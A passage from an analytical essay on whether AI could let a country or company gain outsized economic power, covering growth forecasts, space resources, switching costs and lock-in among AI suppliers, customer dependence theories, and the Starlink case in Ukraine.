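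The leader could outgrow other countries without coercing them, but its government would probably have to use a lot of coercion at home. England's laws were aimed mainly at its own engineers and machine makers. A modern version would forbid AI companies to sell, researchers to publish and perhaps some employees to emigrate, and would imprison those who disobeyed. This goes well beyond the ordinary enforcement of property and contracts. In Davidson's other scenario, a small group seizes power first, so the route is already coercive before the economic part begins.

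### Unclaimed resources in space

Davidson's second argument concerns resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have an overwhelming economic advantage. He isn't sure that a country with 60 percent of world output could take much more than 60 percent of these resources. It might if the first to arrive could keep everyone else out, but other countries would have a strong reason to resist.

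Even if countries divided the solar system's resources in proportion to their economic output, a temporary lead could become permanent. Suppose a country reaches 90 percent of world output because its technology is far ahead. Eventually it approaches the limits of what technology can do, its growth stops, and others can copy all its technology. If it has taken 90 percent of the solar system's resources by then, the others will still have only a tenth of the energy and materials.

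The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming territory in space, so a leader that declared an asteroid its own would violate the treaty. It is unclear whether a country may mine the asteroid and keep what it digs up. A leader might take a very large share of space resources by mining and collecting sunlight without claiming sovereignty, but if it used force to keep latecomers away, the route would no longer be peaceful.

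### Could a single company do it?

Davidson thinks one company is unlikely to outgrow the rest of the world but finds the possibility surprisingly plausible. The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might automate its own research before anyone else, pull ahead quickly, and then buy most of the world's AI chips. He adds that it might lobby for favorable rules or even sabotage its rivals, though sabotage would not count as non-coercive. It is hard to say whether any company could hold such a monopoly for long. While the monopoly lasted, the company would control nearly all of the world's mental labor, because AI would be doing far more thinking than people.

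The company would still need factories, machines and robots. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, or four times yearly world output. The company couldn't buy more than half of that, because even spending $1 trillion a year would barely make a difference. It would have to start with a smaller stock that could build copies of itself, and grow it to more than half the world's total before competitors caught up with its AI.

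He generously assumes that the company acquires $1 trillion of physical capital with nine months left. If that capital doubled every month, it would grow by a factor of 2⁹, or 512, to $512 trillion, which is more than everyone else has combined. The result depends almost entirely on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Capital after nine months | Time to reach $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | 9 months |
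| 3 months | $8 trillion | 26 months |
| 12 months | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years |

Davidson himself estimates a doubling time of about a year for the period just after AGI. At that rate, the company would have less than half a percent of the rest of the world's capital at the end of its nine-month monopoly. To outgrow the rest of the world, it would need to keep that monopoly for most of a decade, or longer if the rest of the world's capital was also growing.

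He later added a note saying that he had measured from the wrong starting point and should have used the AI the company would have just after a "software intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software. Such AI would be much more capable than the first AGI and might design machines that reproduce faster, so he now considers the scenario more plausible. He doesn't give a new doubling time in the note, and a company would need one close to a month.

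Davidson expects diffusion to be less of a problem for a company than for a country, because the company's managers can refuse any sale that would help others catch up. But the government would have strong national security reasons to step in, since factories on this scale could also produce weapons.

No company is near this size today, since none has revenue equal to even 1 percent of world output. But revenue is a poor measure of how close a company is to Davidson's scenario, because a company could earn trillions from software and still own few of the mines and factories it would need.

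### Whether growth will accelerate

The argument depends on AI making growth much faster, and Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect that. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth, ranging from 0.07 percentage points, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, to 30 points, in a model from the research group Epoch AI. The model's lead author, Ege Erdil, says he doesn't personally predict growth that fast in the United States over the next ten years.

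Much of the disagreement is about what AI will be able to do. Acemoglu assumes that companies will profitably automate 4.6 percent of all tasks within ten years. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh assume that AI can do every task within 20 years. In their scenario, growth rises to about 18 percent a year.

How long a country would take to outgrow the rest of the world depends on how much faster it grows. Suppose that without AI, the United States and the rest of the world would both grow at 3 percent a year. If AI adds 1.5 points to American growth, as Goldman Sachs estimates, and nothing elsewhere, the United States needs about 76 years to go from a quarter of world output to half. If it grows at 18 percent instead, it needs about eight years. Under modest forecasts like Goldman Sachs's, other countries would have decades to copy the leader's technology.

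### Weak links

The most developed case for slow growth is *Past Automation and Future A.I*, a preliminary 2026 draft by the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti. They treat the economy as a chain of tasks that all have to get done. For example, a hospital with unlimited free diagnoses still can't treat more patients than its nurses can look after.

How tightly such tasks limit one another depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

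(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 and suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at half of all the work people are paid for, which is about a third of the economy. Output rises by only 18 percent. Software is 2 percent of the economy, and making it infinitely productive would add less than 1 percent to output.

They also simulate how automation might spread over time, with AI contributing to research as well as production. If machines improve at their historical pace across American business, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent above the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. These results depend partly on estimates of how many tasks industries automated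 in the past. They got those estimates by asking ChatGPT and call them "heroic".

Critics mostly dispute how long the weak links will last. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post replying to the paper, predicts earlier automation and therefore growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) counters such optimism by arguing that growth can't take off until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, including decisions about which hypothesis to test. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies checking the machines' work as the last weak link, which would hold back growth even if AI did 99 percent of everything else.

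The 18 percent figure also assumes that people whose work AI takes over don't move to other jobs. Binder points out that if humans still have to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can help with it, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. Under a formula from Erdil and Besiroglu, with σ at 0.3 and 5 percent of tasks impossible to automate, output rises about 3.6-fold if the amount of work on those tasks stays the same, but about 72-fold if everyone moves into them. The actual increase would probably be in between, since many accountants would not do well as nurses or electricians. Jones and Tonetti's longer simulations do let workers move, and growth still accelerates slowly in their main case because automation takes so long.

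Weak links would also affect which country came out ahead. If human labor remained the scarce input, countries with many capable workers would have an advantage. The United States has only about 4 percent of the world's people, so it could hardly outgrow the rest of the world without relying on foreign workers.

### Slow investment and regulation

Even if AI could do every task, someone would have to build the robots. Trammell and Korinek review economic models and find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth, because machines could then reproduce themselves, whereas automating research alone might not be enough. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) explores the possibility that some essential physical tasks will always be too expensive to automate, in which case people would keep doing them however cheap computing became.

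Binder replies that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate machinery, and that robot arms have been strong and precise enough for decades. Using 2017 US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, he calculates how quickly a fully automated economy could reproduce all its own equipment, and gets a doubling time of about a year. It would be 20 months with half of output going to consumers, and closer to two years than one with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants replacing fossil fuels. Since he assumes no new technology, he thinks growth would probably be faster. A reader who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, objected that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is.

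The growth Binder describes is extremely fast, but it doesn't speed up as an economy gets larger, so two countries growing at the same rate keep their relative sizes. Different saving rates could still change those sizes. Suppose the United States reinvests nearly everything and doubles its output every 12 months, while the rest of the world reinvests half and doubles every 20 months. After ten years, American output has doubled ten times and everyone else's six, which raises the American share of world output from 25 to 84 percent. Other countries could copy every invention and still fall behind if they didn't also consume less, though Binder expects competition to push them to do so.

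Recent models of AI research produce accelerating growth. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several fields of research that make one another more productive, while higher output pays for more research. Growth accelerates if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere leads to infinite output within six years. They say bottlenecks don't overturn the result if automation advances fast enough, but Jones and Tonetti doubt that it will. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists possible bottlenecks in AI research itself: human researchers, data, and computing power for training models and running experiments. More capable AI would help less if any of these ran short.

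Factories also take time to build. Erdil and Besiroglu observe that China has sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and briefly reached about 15. The 30 percent growth they call explosive would therefore be only twice the fastest pace on record, and AI would help with the building. This is some evidence against a hard limit, but China was largely installing technology that already existed elsewhere, whereas a leader would have to build things for the first time.

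Governments might also try to slow growth. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because a country that allowed it would gain so much wealth and military power. They expect efforts to restrict AI to work about as well as nuclear arms control, which has limited the spread of nuclear weapons but hasn't stopped it. Binder likewise expects that if one country bans the robots, another will build them. Regulation could still change which country leads. If output can double every year, a rival that goes ahead while the leader delays for two years can quadruple its output in that time.

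## Whether AI suppliers can keep their customers

No company is close to outproducing the rest of the world, but a company that leads in AI could gain power over its customers much sooner. The harder it is for them to leave, the more power it has. The most capable models may be undergoing commoditization, in which rival products become interchangeable and buyers choose on price. A supplier that demands too much would then lose the sale. Or suppliers may be creating lock-in, which keeps customers from leaving even when a rival offers something better or cheaper.

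### The economics of switching costs

Switching costs are what a customer loses in money, time and quality by moving to another supplier. The Oxford economist Paul Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, traces them to any investment a customer has made in its current supplier and would have to repeat with a new one. For example, changing banks requires closing one account and opening another, and changing software requires learning the new program.

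Sellers rarely commit to all their future prices, so they can charge locked-in customers more later. Expecting this, they compete hard for new customers with low introductory prices, a pattern Klemperer calls "bargain-then-ripoff". In the simplest models, the early discount exactly offsets the later overcharging. Klemperer thinks switching costs usually raise profits anyway, though he admits there is little convincing evidence from real markets. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, conclude that firms probably make their products incompatible with rivals' too often, because incompatibility is profitable, especially for firms that already have many customers.

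A simple calculation shows how much a supplier can charge before a customer leaves. Suppose that supplier A's system is worth Q dollars a month more to the customer than the best rival's, that moving to the rival would cost S dollars once, and that the new contract would run for T months. The customer does at least as well by staying if

A's monthly price − rival's monthly price ≤ Q + S/T

Suppose a hospital group gets $20,000 a month of extra value from A's better diagnoses. Switching to the rival would cost $1.2 million to retrain staff, reconnect patient records and test everything again. Spread over a 24-month contract, that is $50,000 a month, so A can charge up to $70,000 a month more than the rival.

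| Situation | Quality lead per month | Switching cost per month | Highest premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $20,000 | $50,000 | $70,000 |
| Rival's system becomes as good | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Rival pays half the cost of moving | $20,000 | $25,000 | $45,000 |
| Contract runs for 60 months | $20,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Rival's system becomes much better | −$60,000 | $50,000 | −$10,000 |

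When models become interchangeable, a supplier loses its quality lead, but switching costs can still help it keep its customers. In the last row, A keeps the group only by charging $10,000 a month less than the rival.

The limit also applies to demands other than higher prices. A supplier that could charge $70,000 a month more might instead ask for patient data, or for the group's public support for a law, as long as the group would rather agree than switch suppliers. The formula leaves out interest and the risk that a move goes wrong. It also assumes that the group has time to plan, and a sudden cut-off could do far more harm than a planned move.

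An introductory discount doesn't remove this hold. If A gave the group $1.2 million off to win the contract, the group might break even, but A could still make demands later.

### Evidence that models are becoming interchangeable

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. If one is nearly as good as the best closed model, customers can always switch to it, and several companies can compete to run it for them.

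Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed models. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date when the leading model was not significantly better. The comparison uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests.

This method favors open models because it counts them as having caught up when they plausibly might have. When Epoch AI required the open model to score higher, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart.

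The true lag may be longer. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests indicate. The post also warns that some private tests may exaggerate the gap, because the outside companies that run open models for testers can make them perform worse. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

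The lead among closed models changes often. OpenAI led Epoch AI's index with GPT-5 from August 2025. The lead then passed to Google in November, back to OpenAI in December, to Google in February 2026, and to OpenAI in March. In the last three changes, the new leader was ahead by about a point or less, well within the index's margin of error, so the top models were probably close substitutes for many customers.

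Prices have fallen too. According to a 2026 policy brief from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, the price of using language models fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026 after adjusting for quality, or roughly by half each year. Over the same period, the number of companies developing such models rose from 9 to 47. The OECD also tracks which models offer the best performance for a given price. Eight developers now have a model in this group, compared with two developers three years ago, and models usually drop out within a few months.

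Open models have also become useful for more valuable work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up* that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025. They consider two Chinese models from 2026, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, capable of many of the programming and office tasks that brought Anthropic its revenue.

### Price per token and cost per task

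Suppliers mostly charge developers by the token, a fragment of a word that the model reads or writes. The cost of a task is the price per token times the number of tokens used, and tasks have been using more tokens. A chatbot might answer a question in a few hundred tokens, while an agent, an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, may read dozens of files and try several approaches. If the price per token falls by 80 percent but a task uses 20 times as many tokens, the task costs four times as much. The OECD warns that the effective cost of using AI could rise for this reason, especially for large users.

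Models also differ in how many tokens they need for the same work, so a lower price per token can overstate how much a customer would save by switching. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, finds in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) that Kimi K3's prices per token were 40 to 50 percent lower than those of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But Kimi K3 used more tokens, so running the same set of tests cost only 29 percent less ($2,437 versus $3,443). It was also less than half as fast.

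### What keeps customers from leaving

An assistant's stored record of past conversations includes details of the user's projects and preferences, and it is hard to move to another supplier. Businesses have more to rebuild when they switch. Taboga lists the permissions and passwords that let an agent into company systems, its connections to other software, and the company's own tests, which engineers have adjusted to one model's behavior.

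Changes by the supplier can impose similar costs. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) reports that hundreds of applications faced costly migrations when OpenAI changed how developers connect to GPT-3.5, and treats this as evidence of lock-in. But a customer who has to rebuild an application anyway may decide to leave, since switching suppliers then adds less cost.

Banks, hospitals and public agencies often require legally enforceable guarantees about how a supplier will handle data and who will pay if something goes wrong. Downloaded model parameters come with no such guarantees, but a cloud company can offer them for an open-weight model that it hosts. This requirement therefore protects large suppliers more than it protects closed models.

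#### Bundling

Bundling means selling several products together. Suppose a firm's office software includes an assistant worth $20 a month per employee to the firm, and a rival's assistant is worth $25. If the rival charges $10 and the included one costs nothing extra, the firm gains $20 by keeping the worse assistant and only $15 by buying the better one.

The AI Now Institute, an advocacy organization critical of large technology companies, describes how Microsoft builds its Copilot assistant into its business software and Google puts its Gemini model into search, email and documents. Such bundling may weaken the link between leading in AI and keeping customers, because a company with ordinary models and excellent distribution could also use it to beat the leader.

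#### Data from use

Having more users also gives a supplier more corrections and examples for training its next model, which could attract still more users. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital (2026)*, a theoretical paper, argues that the outcome depends on the ratio of how strongly data from use improves a model to how quickly that data loses its value. Above a certain ratio, the market tends toward a natural monopoly, in which one company ends up serving nearly everyone even if it does nothing anticompetitive.

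The paper suggests that the industry is crossing this threshold as developers rely more on user feedback and model-generated data. OpenAI's experience gives some reason to doubt this. It has the most consumer subscribers, yet it kept losing and regaining the technical lead, and its share of business spending has fallen. Usage data may still matter for particular jobs, such as programming.

Rivals may also be able to acquire the same knowledge through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Taboga notes that the claims remain contested.

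He gives two reasons why such copying may work less well than it seems. Suppliers can hide a model's intermediate reasoning, which would be the most useful material to copy. And a model that has learned only from good answers doesn't learn how to recover from its own mistakes. If it has a probability ε of going astray at each step, independently of the others, then the chance that it goes astray at least once in a task of T steps is

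1 − (1 − ε)^T

With ε at 0.1 percent, the chance is 1 percent over 10 steps and 63 percent over 1,000. A distilled model might therefore match a leader on short questions but fall far behind on long tasks, often the ones businesses value most. Taboga considers it an open question how long data will protect the leaders.

### The cost of training

The most influential argument that the market will concentrate is about costs. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, divide the cost of a foundation model, a large model that people can adapt to many purposes, into three parts:

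- a very large fixed cost for the initial training,
- a smaller fixed cost for adapting the model to each area of use,
- a low cost for each answer.

This creates economies of scale: a larger supplier has a lower average cost. Suppose that a model costs $1 billion to train and $100 a year per customer to run. To recover the training cost in one year, a supplier with 10 million customers needs $200 from each, while a supplier with 1 million needs $1,100. There are also economies of scope, because the same model can edit text, plan trips, check software and give health advice. A company that sells to many industries can spread the training cost over all of them.

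Competition makes it harder to recover the fixed cost. If two suppliers offer identical models, each can win the other's customers by charging slightly less, until the price falls to the $100 cost of serving one more customer. Under this process, called Bertrand competition, neither supplier ends up earning anything toward the $1 billion. Korinek and Vipra thought the market in 2024 came close to this, with prices that barely covered running costs. Such a market can last only while investors pay for training, so a few surviving suppliers could charge much more later even though prices are low today.

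Training is also getting more expensive. The computing power for Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $130 million in 2023, and spending on leading models had been growing about threefold each year. If that continued, a leading model in 2026 would cost almost $4 billion.

So far, some well-funded newcomers have managed to compete despite high costs. Elon Musk's company xAI reached the top three on a widely used ranking within 17 months of its founding. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a significant lead. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that surpassed the original GPT-4. But only a few companies can spend billions on each new model, and that number may shrink if costs keep growing faster than revenue.

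### Market shares and actual switching

*The Multi-Lab Enterprise (2026)* reports large, rapid changes in how big companies spend money on language models, though the figures are second-hand.

| Supplier | Share of spending in 2023 | Share of spending in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% |
| Google | 7% | 21% |
| All three | 69% | 88% |

The leading company lost nearly half its share in two years, which suggests that customers weren't firmly locked in. But the three companies together gained share, so the market became more concentrated even as its leader changed. Concentration alone doesn't prove that suppliers have power over customers. *Artificial Intelligence (2026)*, a paper on AI supply chains, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's point that a few firms may have most of the sales because they are more efficient.

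The same source on business spending reports that only 11 percent of teams changed supplier in the past year, while 66 percent upgraded to a newer model from a supplier they already used. Suppliers' shares could still change quickly because total spending was growing and businesses mostly added suppliers instead of replacing them. The quick change also fits Klemperer's "fat-cat" effect, in which a supplier with many locked-in customers gains more from charging them high prices than from winning new customers. Newcomers can then win those new customers, so large shares tend to shrink. Anthropic's popularity with programmers may be a simpler explanation.

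A business that uses several AI suppliers can more easily leave any one of them. If it uses both OpenAI and Google, for example, it has trained its staff and negotiated contracts with both, so it has already done part of the work of switching.

The most detailed data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through a single connection. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) examines its records from January to April 2025. New models gained users within weeks, and popular applications typically used several models. But when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it mostly took usage from the previous version of Claude, and usage of rival models didn't visibly fall. Developers kept using Claude 3.7 Sonnet even though Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost less than half as much per input token and scored higher on a programming test. Fradkin can't tell whether they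 stayed because Claude was better in ways the tests didn't measure, or because of its brand or its fit with their tools.

OpenRouter's *State of AI (2026)* finds almost no relation between a model's price and its usage, and concludes that closed suppliers keep their pricing power for important work. That conclusion is shaky because expensive models are often better, and customers may be paying for the higher quality. Fradkin points out that measuring how customers respond to price would require tracking usage of the same model as its price changes.

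Open models have since taken a much larger share of this marketplace. According to Taboga, closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 62 percent of its tokens in a week of January 2026 and 23 percent in a week of July. Use of these closed models still nearly tripled, from 4.6 trillion tokens a week to 13.2 trillion, because total usage grew almost eightfold.

Token counts overstate the change in spending. An earlier study covering May to September 2025 found that closed models cost about six times as much per token as open ones. If that ratio still held, and everything else sold at the open-model price, 23 percent of the tokens would account for about 64 percent of the spending. OpenRouter's users can also switch unusually easily, so they are a poor guide to how readily a hospital or a ministry would switch.

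Some companies do leave when the savings are large enough. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. If moving costs $1.2 million and halves the bill, a firm that spends $10,000 a month on AI needs 20 years to recover the cost, while a firm that spends $1 million a month needs less than three months. As agents use more tokens, more firms will have bills large enough to justify a move. But agents will also become more deeply integrated into company systems, which will make moving more expensive. It isn't clear which effect will be larger.

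### Chips, clouds, models and applications

Whether customers are locked in depends on which product they buy. The OECD divides the market into layers, from chips at the bottom to the applications people use.

| Layer | Concentration | What holds customers | Likely strength of lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors (GPUs) in 2023 | Software written for its chips, few other suppliers, long development times | Strong |
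| Cloud computing | Three companies had 74% of the world market in 2023 | Cost of moving data and systems, bundles, shortage of capacity | Fairly strong |
| Models | Eight developers offered the best performance for some price in 2026 | Quality lead, tests and instructions tuned to one model | Weak |
| Applications | Varies by use | Stored memory, permissions, habit, bundles | Mixed |

The figures and most of the mechanisms come from the OECD, but the ratings in the last column are rougher judgments. The chip and cloud figures are several years old.

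Even if models become commodities, customers still depend on the companies that supply chips and computing power. A business that replaces Claude with a downloaded model will probably run it on Nvidia chips rented from one of the large cloud companies. Nvidia's quarterly revenue grew from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026, while open models were getting better and cheaper. Within days of releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot AI had to stop accepting new subscribers because it lacked the capacity to serve them.

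Taboga argues that open models move profits between layers without eliminating them. Free web-server programs had a similar effect in the 1990s. They helped create the commercial internet, which increased demand for paid databases and later for cloud computing. In his view, a firm that controls a bottleneck benefits when everything around it becomes cheap.

Stock prices give some support to this view. In the days around Kimi K3's release in July 2026, shares in the Chinese model developers Zhipu AI and MiniMax fell by 35 and 17 percent. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models but have large cloud businesses and many other products, fell by about 1 percent. Taboga doesn't claim that the release caused these movements, because other major news broke in the same days, including a renewed escalation of the war between the United States and Iran.

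A company that sells chips or cloud services might therefore be best placed to gain a lasting hold on customers, even if another company has the best model. Google, Microsoft and Amazon already sell at several layers of the AI supply chain, so a customer who switches models may still buy everything else from the same company.

A leading country could also have a stronger hold on customers than any of its companies does. A European ministry that switches from OpenAI to Google still depends on the United States. The OECD reports that the overwhelming majority of leading models come from the United States or China. Competition among American companies protects the ministry from high prices, but not from a rule that binds all of them, such as an export control.

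### If AI automates AI research

Much of the evidence for commoditization is that rivals have caught up within months. Automated AI research could make catching up harder. In *Neural Network Effects*, a summary for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Korinek describes "intelligence feedback loops", in which a company uses its best AI to develop the next generation faster and might pull far ahead.

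If AI progress became three times as fast and open models stayed four months behind, the gap would equal a full year of progress at today's pace. In the hospital example, the value of the quality lead might rise from $20,000 to $500,000 a month. The supplier could then charge up to $550,000 a month more than its rival, with only $50,000 of that coming from switching costs. Even if customers could easily move their data, they would stay because nothing else was nearly as good.

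Rivals could automate their own research too, so the lead would grow only if the leader's advantage outweighed the spread of technology to rivals. There is little sign of a runaway lead so far. Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag rose from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026, and Taboga sees no tendency for closed models to pull away. But these comparisons can miss models a company keeps to itself. Anthropic restricted its Mythos models to selected companies for cybersecurity reasons, and the OECD warns that selective access of this kind can give large incumbents an advantage in other markets. A company with a growing lead might earn more by using its best model in its own businesses than by selling it, and its rivals could then neither buy the model nor learn from its answers.

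## How voluntary adoption turns into dependence

A customer that needs two years to switch suppliers may be in serious trouble if its current supplier cuts it off tomorrow. This dependence can arise even when every customer signs up willingly and nobody plans it.

### From adoption to deference

Suppose a company sells an AI system that processes claims for health insurers. The insurers might come to depend on it in four steps:

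1. Each insurer adopts the system because its rivals have, and it would lose business if its own claims were slower and more expensive.
2. The old way of working withers. Experienced claims staff retire, colleges stop training new ones, and the firms that sold the older software close.
3. Leaving becomes costly, because an insurer would have to rebuild what it used to have.
4. Insurers start avoiding anything that might displease the supplier, although it has asked for nothing.

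Each insurer can have good reason to adopt the system even if they all end up worse off when everyone does. Suppose the system saves an insurer $2 million a year after fees, but relying on a single supplier exposes it to later demands that cost an average of $4 million a year. An insurer that adopts alone also wins $10 million of business from its rivals, and one that holds out alone loses $10 million.

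| | Other insurers stay out | Other insurers adopt |
|---|---|---|
| This insurer stays out | $0 | −$10 million |
| This insurer adopts | +$8 million | −$2 million |

Each insurer does better by adopting, whatever the others do. So they all adopt, and each ends up $2 million a year worse off than if none had. They might have avoided this by agreeing to keep a second supplier in business, though competition law often restricts agreements between rivals. Patients may still gain from lower premiums, and if the later demands cost less than $2 million, the insurers gain too.

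Each adoption also makes the others riskier. An insurer that is alone in adopting AI can hire experienced staff from its rivals if something goes wrong, but once every insurer has adopted it, few such people are left to hire.

Some evidence suggests that skills fade quickly. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues examined four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the centers introduced it and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study wasn't a randomized trial, so differences between the patients may explain part of the drop.

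### Emerson's rule

The American sociologist Richard Emerson worked out how dependence gives power to the other side. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, proposes that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A:

Pab = Dba

B depends on A more the more B wants what A provides, and less the more easily B can get it elsewhere. A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. This power is a potential, and an observer sees it only when A demands something B doesn't want to do.

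Emerson illustrates the rule with two children, A and B, who have only each other to play with. A third child then befriends A but not B. A now needs B less, so Emerson predicts that A will slowly come to dominate B, and that B will say yes to A more often. This can happen without any of the children understanding it. An AI supplier might gain power over an early customer in the same way as it signs up others, even if their contract never changes.

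Suppose an insurer has lost its old claims department and would lose $30 million a month without the AI system. The supplier would lose $2 million a month in fees, so ending the arrangement would cost the insurer 15 times as much. The insurer could face this loss even if adopting the system had gained it only $2 million a year.

The time each side needs to find a replacement matters as much as the monthly loss.

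| Situation | Insurer's total loss | Supplier's total loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both need 12 months | $360 million | $24 million | 15 |
| Supplier finds a new customer in 3 months | $360 million | $6 million | 60 |
| Insurer also has a backup that takes over in 1 month | $30 million | $6 million | 5 |

These ratios leave out the supplier's other customers, who would notice a cut-off. If the supplier had 500 customers each paying $2 million a month, and 5 percent of them left in alarm, it would lose another $50 million a month, which is more than the insurer loses. But customers can leave only if they have somewhere to go, so this restraint weakens as they become more dependent.

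Emerson's rule also explains why customers might defer to a supplier that has threatened nobody. Suppose the insurer thinks that publicly supporting a new AI regulation has a 1 percent chance of losing it the service for a year. The expected loss is 1 percent of $360 million, or $3.6 million. The insurer will keep quiet unless the regulation is worth more to it than that, even if the supplier has no opinion about the regulation.

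Over time, the insurer's managers may come to believe the regulation is a bad idea anyway. Emerson calls this "cost reduction", where the weaker party changes its values so that going along hurts less. This deference is the hardest of the four steps to document, because a customer who keeps quiet out of fear looks like one who agrees.

### Hirschman on trade as influence

The economist Albert Hirschman described the same asymmetry between countries in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He distinguished two ways trade makes a country powerful. Through the supply effect, imports give it more of the goods it would need in a war. Through the influence effect, its trading partners come to need it, so they will give up a lot to keep the trade going.

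His main example was Nazi Germany's trade with southeastern Europe. In 1938, Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's imports and exports, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 percent of Germany's. Stopping the trade would have been a disaster for Bulgaria but barely noticeable in Germany. Germany had often paid more than the world price for its neighbors' farm products, which made it harder for them to sell elsewhere.

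Hirschman argued that a country gains influence over its trading partners by offering them a better deal than anyone else does, because they would lose that benefit if the trade stopped. A very good, very cheap AI service could therefore create more dependence than a mediocre one, even if its supplier had no political aims.

The supply effect has modern counterparts too. In an article on interest.co.nz, the economist Barry Eichengreen points to countries that are stockpiling rare earths, making more of their own semiconductors and moving trade toward friendly partners.

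Hirschman later decided that his theory was incomplete. In *Beyond asymmetry*, first published in 1978, he argued that a country that depends heavily on one partner thinks about that dependence constantly, while the partner has many other concerns. The dependent country may therefore try harder to escape than the partner tries to keep it. This is a good reason to doubt that such asymmetries last forever, but it may be weaker for AI, since a supplier could assign AI agents to watch every account closely.

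### Chokepoints and surveillance

Bulgaria depended on Germany directly, but today a government can also gain power over foreigners through a private company that both sides use. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, argue that networks of finance and information tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers connect to the participants that already have the most connections. Companies build these hubs to make money, and governments later discover that they can use them.

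The two political scientists describe two ways of doing so:

- The panopticon effect is surveillance: a government that has legal authority over a hub obtains the information passing through it.
- The chokepoint effect is exclusion: the government makes the hub cut somebody off.

A government with a network's hub on its territory also needs laws and institutions that let it order the hub's operators to hand over information or cut others off. Farrell and Newman find that the United States and its allies could do both through the network that banks use to send payment messages, as long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States could gather information by itself, but it had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries off.

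A country whose companies ran the world's AI systems might be able to do both. A trade ministry that used a foreign AI assistant to prepare for negotiations would send it drafts, fallback positions and legal doubts. The supplier's government could learn a lot from these without interrupting the service.

The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye were less worried, as they expected networks to develop several hubs and become less lopsided over time. Farrell and Newman exclude from their argument ordinary commodities that many suppliers sell without network infrastructure. AI models may come to resemble such commodities, but chips and cloud services are much less like them.

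### Four cases of withheld service

#### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine's army came to depend on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. That September, Ukraine tried to attack Russian ships near Crimea with naval drones that needed a Starlink connection. Walter Isaacson originally wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had told engineers to switch off coverage near the coast. Musk replied that there had been no coverage to switch off and that he had refused an emergency request to extend it. Isaacson then corrected his account.

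Events in the Kherson region later that month are still disputed. Reuters, citing three people familiar with the order, reported in July 2025 that Musk had cut coverage there during a Ukrainian advance. A Ukrainian official said this stalled the operation to surround Russian troops in the town of Beryslav. SpaceX disputed the report.

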